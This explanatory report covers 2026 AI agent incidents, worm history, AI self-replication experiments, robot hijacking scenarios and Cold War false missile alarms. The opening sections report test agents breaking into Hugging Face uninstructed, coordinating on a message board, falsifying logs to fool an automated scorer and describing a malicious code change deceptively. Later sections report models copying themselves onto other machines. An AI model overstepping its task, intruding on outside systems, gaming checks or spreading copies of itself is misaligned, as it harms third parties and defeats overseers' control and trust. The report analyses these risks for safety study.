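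Incidents reported in the autumn are harder to classify, because a human attacker may have chosen the target even if the agent worked autonomously. They count as uninstructed actions only if it turns out that nobody ordered them. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described an intrusion into Anthropic through another company's software. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was seeking its cloud credentials, and that related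 attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

An incident at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, shows why the distinction matters. The company disclosed on 30 October that an intruder had reached internal systems and customers' names and email addresses. It attributed the breach to an external actor using AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. The headlines resembled those of the summer, even though in this case an attacker was using the agents.

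*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026), a legal commentary from November, briefly mentions that agents in training or evaluation had altered a third party's database. This case may be more serious than the brief mention suggests. In most of the other incidents, the agents copied or read information, but altered records can mislead the people who rely on them, and the owner may not notice for some time.

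### How often agents overstepped

A list of incidents does not show how likely an agent is to overstep, because it omits the runs in which nothing happened. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched in July, but "tens of thousands" implies at least 20,000, so no more than 6 per cent used the message board and no more than 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face. Both figures come from a test of hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would overstep while booking flights or sorting invoices.

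The agents also strongly influenced one another, which an average does not show. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. If each had joined independently with a probability of 3.5 per cent, about 19 would have taken part, but at least 480 did, or more than 90 per cent. Most had found the board while looking for a way round an impossible task, so they were not typical agents. Even so, the difference is large enough that anyone estimating the risk from many copies of one model would need to know whether the copies can communicate.

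After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. It found that these safeguards could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and nobody independent has confirmed them. If a rate of 3.5 per cent fell by a factor of 100, a million comparable runs would still produce about 350 intrusions.

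### Test failures or goal-directed intrusion?

Readers of the same reports disagree about how worrying these incidents are. The reassuring view is that they were failures of testing. OpenAI took a model that it had trained never to give up, removed its safeguards, gave it impossible tasks and left a way out of the sandbox. The company calls the result an "outlier scenario". Security engineers already know the remedies, which include stronger barriers, better monitoring and tests that work. The confirmed damage did not include any interruption to a public service, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event the company had seen.

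People alarmed by the incident focus on what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Hundreds of them pursued a goal that no person had set, divided the work, changed their methods when something failed and continued despite acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

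OpenAI's findings about its own training weaken the claim that this was an outlier. Its reviewers found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that this behaviour became more common during training. The messages between agents in May and the actions of a different model on 19 July also show that the problem extended beyond one test and one model. Agents also overstepped when nobody had asked them to hack. On the US government websites, they were gathering information, and Altman linked the company's wider review to internet access during "training and evaluation", as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported.

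The alarmed reading also has a weakness, because it often depends on untested claims about what the agents might have done next. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months. The agents stayed close to the narrow aim of passing a test, and their willingness to break into a company for that purpose is weak evidence that they would be willing to attack a power grid.

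The records can't be fully trusted. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description, which the investigators consider deceptive. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out.

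On balance, the evidence supports the alarmed accounts that the agents carried out a coordinated intrusion without instruction, but also the reassuring accounts that the damage has been limited so far. It is less certain how much protection the special conditions of a test offer, since AI companies run such tests all the time and OpenAI overlooked this one for days.

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued that the same breach would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The model was OpenAI's, and on the day the company came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed it had meant no harm. Five days earlier, his staff had known only that an autonomous system was responsible. They assumed there was an attacker and wondered which model "the attacker" had used.

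## Can a small number of autonomous machines threaten a state?

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the confirmed damage was modest. Single computer programs have done far more harm by copying themselves, so the number of machines at the start of an attack is a poor guide to the harm it will do. That harm depends more on how fast the copies multiply, what they can reach and how soon people remove them.

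### Worms that began with one program

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research centres. The worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them within hours, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The worm got in through two flaws in common software and through weak passwords.

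The worm deleted nothing, but copies piled up on the same machines until they slowed to a crawl. Morris had tried to avoid this by making each new copy check whether another was already running. He feared that administrators would fake the answer to keep the worm out, so he made one copy in seven stay regardless, which was far too many. He had intended the program to spread, but not to disable research centres across the country.

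Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. The figure of 6,000 reportedly came from assuming that the whole internet had the same infection rate as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 10 per cent. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The low end of that loss estimate must be too low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time.

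University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. A group at Berkeley published repairs about a day after it appeared, and by Friday evening, two days after its release, most sites had removed it. Many administrators had disconnected their computers, which kept the worm out but cut them off from news of the repairs. Nobody had a plan for such an emergency, and users did not know whom to tell. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses. GAO wanted another body to set security policy for the whole internet. It also warned that prosecutors had never used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 in such a case, but a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990.

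Fourteen years later, in January 2003, the Slammer worm spread too fast for any human response. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had warned that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of computers, and Slammer showed that the warning was right. The number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, a number that a single copy would reach in under two and a half minutes at that rate. In practice, its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it after about three minutes, but it still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

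Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that its traffic alone disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Airlines also cancelled flights. Many administrators began blocking the traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but protected hardly any computers, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable one. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said that to remove the worm, administrators had only to restart the server, install the patch or close one network port.

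The worm agent.btz was much slower, and much harder to remove. It entered US military networks, including classified ones, in 2008 after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, later described it as the most significant breach of US military computers ever, and blamed a foreign intelligence service. The Pentagon banned removable drives and spent about 14 months cleaning its machines. The breach helped persuade the defence secretary to order the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009.

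Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, infected about 100,000 computers but harmed almost none of them. It was designed to find the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially admitted it.

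The worm NotPetya did the most damage. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence officers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, according to US prosecutors. It spread automatically inside each network it reached and made the computers unusable. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and Kyiv's main airport, and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl went offline. It also crippled foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, which had to reinstall about 49,000 computers and servers.

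| Worm | Computers infected | Known cost | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 1,000–6,000 | $100,000–$10 million | Programmers published repairs within about a day |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | No agreed total | It ran out of vulnerable computers; owners restarted and repaired them |
| agent.btz, 2008 | No official count | About 14 months of cleaning | The Pentagon banned removable drives and cleaned its machines |
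| Stuxnet, 2010 | About 100,000 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Owners repaired the flaws; its authors had set an end date in 2012 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No agreed total; about 49,000 at Maersk | Over $10 billion, by a White House estimate | It did not search the wider internet and disabled the computers it used |

The damage these worms did had little relation to the number of computers they infected. Stuxnet infected far more computers than the Morris worm, but it set back a nuclear programme through only a handful of them. None of the five worms brought down a government, although NotPetya interrupted several basic services that national security is meant to protect. Because people wrote and released all five, the worms are evidence of what a self-copying program can do, but not of how likely an AI agent is to become one.

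### When the starting number matters

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, and the same measure works for programs that copy themselves. For a program, R is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it. An outbreak with R below 1 dies out, while one with R above 1 grows until it runs short of targets or defenders bring R down.

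Suppose that an operator loses track of ten copies of an agent and that R is 0.8. The ten copies make eight more, those eight make 6.4 on average, then 5.12, and so on. The total approaches

10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50.

When R is below 1, N starting copies yield about N / (1 − R) in all, so the total is proportional to the starting number. At an R of 0.8, ten copies yield 50 and 1,000 yield 5,000. The total also depends on R, especially when R is close to 1. If R rises from 0.8 to 0.95, ten copies yield 200 instead of 50, the same increase as starting with four times as many.

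When each copy produces more than one new copy on average, the starting number mainly affects the timing. If the copies double every six hours, ten copies need about 40 hours to become 1,000, because a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings. An outbreak that starts with ten copies therefore reaches a million, if there are that many suitable computers, after about 100 hours, compared with 60 for one that starts with 1,000. The delay helps less when the program spreads faster. Forty hours would have been enough to publish the repairs for the Morris worm. At Slammer's speed, starting with a hundredth as many copies would have delayed the outbreak by less than a minute.

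A very small outbreak may also die out by luck even if R is above 1, because somebody may remove the only copy before it multiplies. In a simple model in which copies appear and disappear at steady rates, the descendants of one copy die out with a probability of 1/R. If R is 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one copy dies out two times out of three, but one that starts with ten copies dies out less than 2 per cent of the time. Growing from one copy to ten can therefore matter more than growing from ten to 1,000.

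R depends on how quickly defenders find the copies as well as on the program itself. An agent that copies itself once every two days and survives for four days has an R of 2. If defenders find each copy within a day, R falls to 0.5, though the agent is as capable as before. But defenders have to be able to find the copies. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm than Slammer might stop searching once it had infected every vulnerable machine, and lie dormant on 75,000 computers to do harm later.

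The size of their weights also limits how easily AI agents can spread. Slammer was 376 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text. A mid-sized AI model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes in a common format, more than a hundred million times as much. Each copy also needs hardware, which someone has to pay for unless the copy uses another person's computers unnoticed. In June 2026, researchers demonstrated a worm that avoids this cost by running a freely available model on the computers it breaks into. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop defences quickly.

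### Can AI models copy themselves?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided self-replication into obtaining resources, taking the weights, installing them on a new machine and staying there. The five leading models they tested managed many of the separate tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. In tests of seven models, AISI found them consistently good at obtaining computing power, but they struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

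By May 2026, some AI models could, under favourable conditions, break into a computer, install a model there and start it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California. Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude Opus models installed Qwen instead, because their own weights are secret.

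| Model tested | Model it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |

Antena 3's Romanian report *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* describes a run in which the smaller Qwen model, after a single prompt, spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it while the last copy was still working.

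The reproduction number, R, depends on both these success rates and how many attempts a copy can make before somebody removes it. With one attempt each, Qwen copies that succeed 33 per cent of the time would soon die out, and ten of them would yield about 15 in all. With six attempts each, R would be about 2. The 81 per cent rate would apply only to the first round of copying, because Opus installed Qwen and the next generation would have had only Qwen's ability to continue.

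The researchers had planted the security flaws in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", as reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) reports that a different worm study had an overall success rate of about 37 per cent for a full attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered that high enough to be concerning but still poor.

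In a study published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic tested whether small models could run on cheap household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two main experiments. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. In the other, the researchers placed an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only freely available model to complete the whole sequence of steps, while smaller models completed only individual steps.

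Neither experiment produced a model that could both run on cheap devices and spread between them. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, also objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread and that the target machines required no password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" but still had not demonstrated the headline claim. His objection is strong against any claim that such a worm already exists, but weaker against Anthropic's forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report, also notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

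A single repair can stop an ordinary worm, as it did with Slammer, because the worm works only on the systems its author prepared it for. A program that adapts to new machines and passes on what it has learned would be harder to stop this way. Two further results suggest that an AI worm might do both. A model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. When models left notes for later copies, success at this kind of setup rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent over five generations.

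Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can in principle replicate and evolve, either by copying and altering their own weights or by training a new model on their output. Hintze also found that the second method remains technically and economically infeasible for large models, but a large model could still reproduce if it can copy its own files.

Most of these experiments tested what a model could do when told to spread, not whether it would spread uninstructed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test that comes closer to the second question. Agents have to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down, and the researchers observe whether the agents copy themselves in response. Any such copying would be a means to an assigned goal, much as the break-in at Hugging Face was for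 agents trying to pass a test.

### Warnings of swarms, and doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about swarms of AI agents in September 2026, and the company's October study developed part of that concern. Anthropic expects "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control. One possible form is a slow "digital slime mold" spread over insecure devices, in a passage from the study quoted by Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic presents this as a prediction that goes beyond its experiments. The company sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning about freely available ones, although that does not make its measurements wrong.

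The slime mould would grow slowly. News reports give its doubling time as about a day or a few days. If it doubled every day, ten copies would become a million in about 17 days; if it doubled every three days, that would take about 50. Defenders would have weeks to respond, compared with minutes for Slammer, provided they noticed it. But there would be no central computer to switch off, so somebody would have to clean or disconnect the devices one by one, and few people check their televisions for unusual software.

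Some people doubt that the spread would get that far. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the security expert Watkins said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself. O'Reilly argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be very conspicuous. Watkins worried mainly about human attackers using AI, and O'Reilly noted that malware has been copying itself for decades.

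Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton University, gave a broader reason for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and institutions took time to adopt them. They argue that a capable model's power depends on the access and resources people give it, so ordinary safeguards such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs can provide much of the protection needed. They also argue that governments should invest in resilience instead of assuming a sudden loss of control.

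The argument about size is convincing for the most powerful models, which need data centres, but it becomes weaker as small models improve. In Palisade's tests, the Qwen model with 27 billion parameters ran on a single graphics processor and did better than the one with 122 billion. Insecure devices are also plentiful. According to Cybernews, the Kimwolf network of hijacked machines included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. If each copy of a mid-sized model needed 15 such devices, a network of that size could hold about 120,000 copies. They would be slow, and a copy might fail whenever one of its devices went offline. Kimwolf also shows that criminals can capture such devices without AI, so an AI worm would have to compete with simpler programs for the same hardware.

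The "normal technology" argument depends on the safeguards working, and OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent the July attack. Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out, which supports the argument's emphasis on resilience, but protecting one company's systems this way would not remove agents from thousands of televisions. On present evidence, an AI agent is unlikely to spread rapidly worldwide, but a slow spread of small models across neglected devices is plausible enough to prepare for.

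### Drones and robots

Drones cannot copy themselves, so an attacker has to build, buy or hijack every machine, but a small number can still do serious military damage. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled close to the bases in wooden cabins on lorries. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Analysts using satellite images identified roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged aircraft. The aircraft hit included long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, some of them at bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

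The strike is much better evidence about what a small number of drones can do than about autonomy. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own remote pilot. The security service said that some drones lost their signal and continued on a planned route with the help of AI. People had chosen the targets, prepared the attack for more than 18 months and driven the drones into position. Even on the US estimate, the operation weakened part of Russia's nuclear forces, but Russia kept its government and territory and continued to use its bombers. A state with fewer bombers, or with all of them at one base, would have been more vulnerable to the same 117 drones.

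An attacker who could take control of robots already inside a country might not need to smuggle any in. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if artificial general intelligence took control of household robots, self-driving vehicles and delivery drones. They worry that millions of robots may share a weakness and that a single software update could turn them into weapons. A hostile state could exploit that weakness, or possibly an AI system acting by itself. The paper does not cover robots that an enemy builds for war.

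In the paper's most detailed scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. The scenario assumes technology that does not yet exist, and the paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when, if ever, artificial general intelligence will arrive. Somebody would also have to obtain and load the explosives, which a hijacked car cannot do. Robots with capable hands might be able to, and Vermeer and colleagues worry most about machines that combine mobility, dexterity and onboard computing power.

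Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting what each robot can do. A gardening robot could have a low top speed, and a robot that never needs to lift anything could go without arms. Robots might accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and they might carry a receiver that can trigger a safe stop. Governments could ban armed, generally capable robots from civilian use and keep other robots away from sensitive sites. They admit that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

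Updating robots only at authorised stations would prevent an attacker from taking over a robot on the street, but not an attack like NotPetya, which arrived in a legitimate supplier's update. If an attacker got into a manufacturer's systems, the authorised stations would deliver malicious software to every robot that recharged there. A stop signal that works on all robots could also let an attacker disable ambulances and delivery vehicles at once, unless its designers protected it very well.

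### Conditions that matter more than number

A small number of autonomous machines can threaten a state, but only if something else makes up for their lack of numbers. The worms usually exploited a weakness that thousands of computers shared. Running widely used software helps an owner when the supplier fixes such a weakness quickly, but hurts when the supplier's own update carries the attack. The Ukrainian drones had a valuable target in the open. A single agent could create an emergency if it controlled a regional power network, whereas ten agents on forgotten televisions are a nuisance.

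The connections between systems also determine how far the damage spreads. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems that leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects similar accidents with AI and compares them to a campfire, which can burn out or ignite a dry forest, depending on its surroundings. Using earlier cyber incidents and disasters as a guide, he describes plausible AI accidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars or more, all well below a national catastrophe. Many such accidents could still add up to a very large loss, and they become more serious if they can spread through supply chains and infrastructure.

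Recovery can matter as much as prevention. A worm that spreads in minutes but disappears when people restart their computers may do less lasting harm than one that takes 14 months to remove. A country that can run its hospitals and water plants by hand for a week can tolerate a longer outage than one that has dismissed the workers who knew how to do this. Vermeer and colleagues warn that human repair workers may be scarce after an attack if robots have taken over their jobs.

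On the first day, a government may not know whether an outbreak will grow or die out. Ten copies with an R of 0.8 look the same as ten with an R of 2 until the next generation appears. If the government waits for large numbers before acting, it loses most of the time it had to respond while the outbreak was small, but treating every ten copies as the beginning of a catastrophe will often mean shutting down services to stop an outbreak that was already dying out.

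## How have military crisis teams handled false alarms from computers?

Officers who watched for nuclear attack during the Cold War also had to interpret alarms before they could confirm them. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Four times between November 1979 and June 1980, screens at US command posts showed large Soviet attacks when nobody had launched anything. Declassified records show how the officers recognised the errors and what their forces did in the meantime.

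### How NORAD judged a warning

North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged missile warnings using two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's burning motor, and minutes later radars on the ground tracked the missile itself. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) considered the use of both kinds a critical feature of the design, because officers could check ambiguous data from one against the other.

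NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from some of the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

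When the data suggested a launch, the duty officers held a conference by telephone, which could rise through three levels:

| Conference | Who joined | Reason for calling it | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | A detection to evaluate, or a change to the sensors | 3,703 routine; 147 for possible threats to North America |
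| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A possible threat | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | A threat that persisted | 0 |

Officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, so they knew from experience that nearly every alarm was harmless. This probably helped them stay calm, but it could also have made them slow to believe a real warning.

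NORAD's commander decided whether the data indicated a threat and told the other posts how much confidence he had in the system. The phrase "high confidence" could mislead, as a false alarm on 3 October 1979 showed. A west coast radar indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the threat assessment conference at 4 a.m. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

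The radar had detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit. High confidence apparently meant that the equipment was working properly, and working equipment could still track a harmless object. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a further conference, NUCFLASH, that would have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. He decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

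### Exercise data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system, and screens at the command posts showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the simulated attack at 1,400 missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

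Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that sensor data had revealed the error, in a memo that Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski with *NORAD False Alarm*. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars had found no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute, and the conference judged the attack false in less than six.

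By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither Carter nor Brown was on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), by contrast, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within days and had access to the records, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

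The best-known story about these alarms is less certain. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then rang back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November date. But he was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the exact timing depends on both men's memories.

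NORAD had been testing software on the computers it used for live warnings. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre away from the mountain. NORAD's commander still could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and engineers could never reproduce it exactly.

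### A failed chip

The next alarms began on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At about the same time, the reserve centre's screen showed 9,000. The display was so short that the officers took no action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the false data returned and lasted much longer. The timetable below combines Brown's account to Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), with a NORAD talking paper by Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*.

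| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles, then 200 within seconds |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| About 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| About 24 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
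| About 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that the posts had three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers on their screens. At one point, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. NORAD's own screens showed no attack because the error arose in the equipment that sent its results to the other posts, and NORAD could not see what it was sending them.

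The duty officer called a more serious conference ten minutes later, even though everyone already doubted the data. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But under Pacific Command's procedures, such a conference was a reason to launch its airborne command post. The aircraft took off even though NORAD had already judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post also taxied into position, but according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown, the senior watch officer held it on the ground.

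Investigators traced the fault to a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos at random. This explains the reports of 2, 200 and 2,020 missiles, but not the 9,000 on 28 May. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

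On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June, partly to reproduce the error, and the error recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and SAC's crews again started their engines. Brown told Carter that NORAD immediately assessed "no confidence" in the displays. The missile display conference lasted about two minutes, but SAC's alert ended only 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference for that day. This is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that afternoon, reports that the alarm stayed below that level.

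NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also changed the test message so it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. A permanent telephone link allowed officers to overrule a false display by voice. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. These changes dealt with the faults that had caused the alarms, but in 1985 GAO found that false events "have not stopped".

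### Petrov's five missiles

A Soviet officer faced a similar decision with much less information on 26 September 1983. It was a tense year. A speech by Yuri Andropov, the former KGB chief who led the Soviet Union in 1983, shows that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system indicated one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away, and waiting for them to confirm the launches would have used up much of the time his leaders had to respond. He reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. The satellites had apparently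 registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

The usual claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. Much of the story comes from his own interviews, in which he put the odds that the attack was real at about even. He did not control any missiles. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no country could decide on a nuclear strike based on data from a single system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm an attack. But frightened leaders might not have followed those rules if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

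### A shared warning centre

In 1999, Russia and the United States tried a different way of checking alarms by putting officers from both countries in one room. Engineers feared that older software, which recorded only the last two digits of a year, would fail on 1 January 2000. The officers therefore watched US warning data together at the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, a temporary centre in Colorado Springs with telephone lines to Moscow.

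The date change caused no missile alarm. The staff did see Russia fire short-range missiles into Chechnya, which somebody might have misread if other systems had been failing. The centre closed in January 2000. That June, the two presidents agreed to open a permanent one in Moscow, but it never began work. Such a centre lets officers ask the supposed attacker directly about an alarm, although an attacker could lie.

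### Confirmation, plausibility and time

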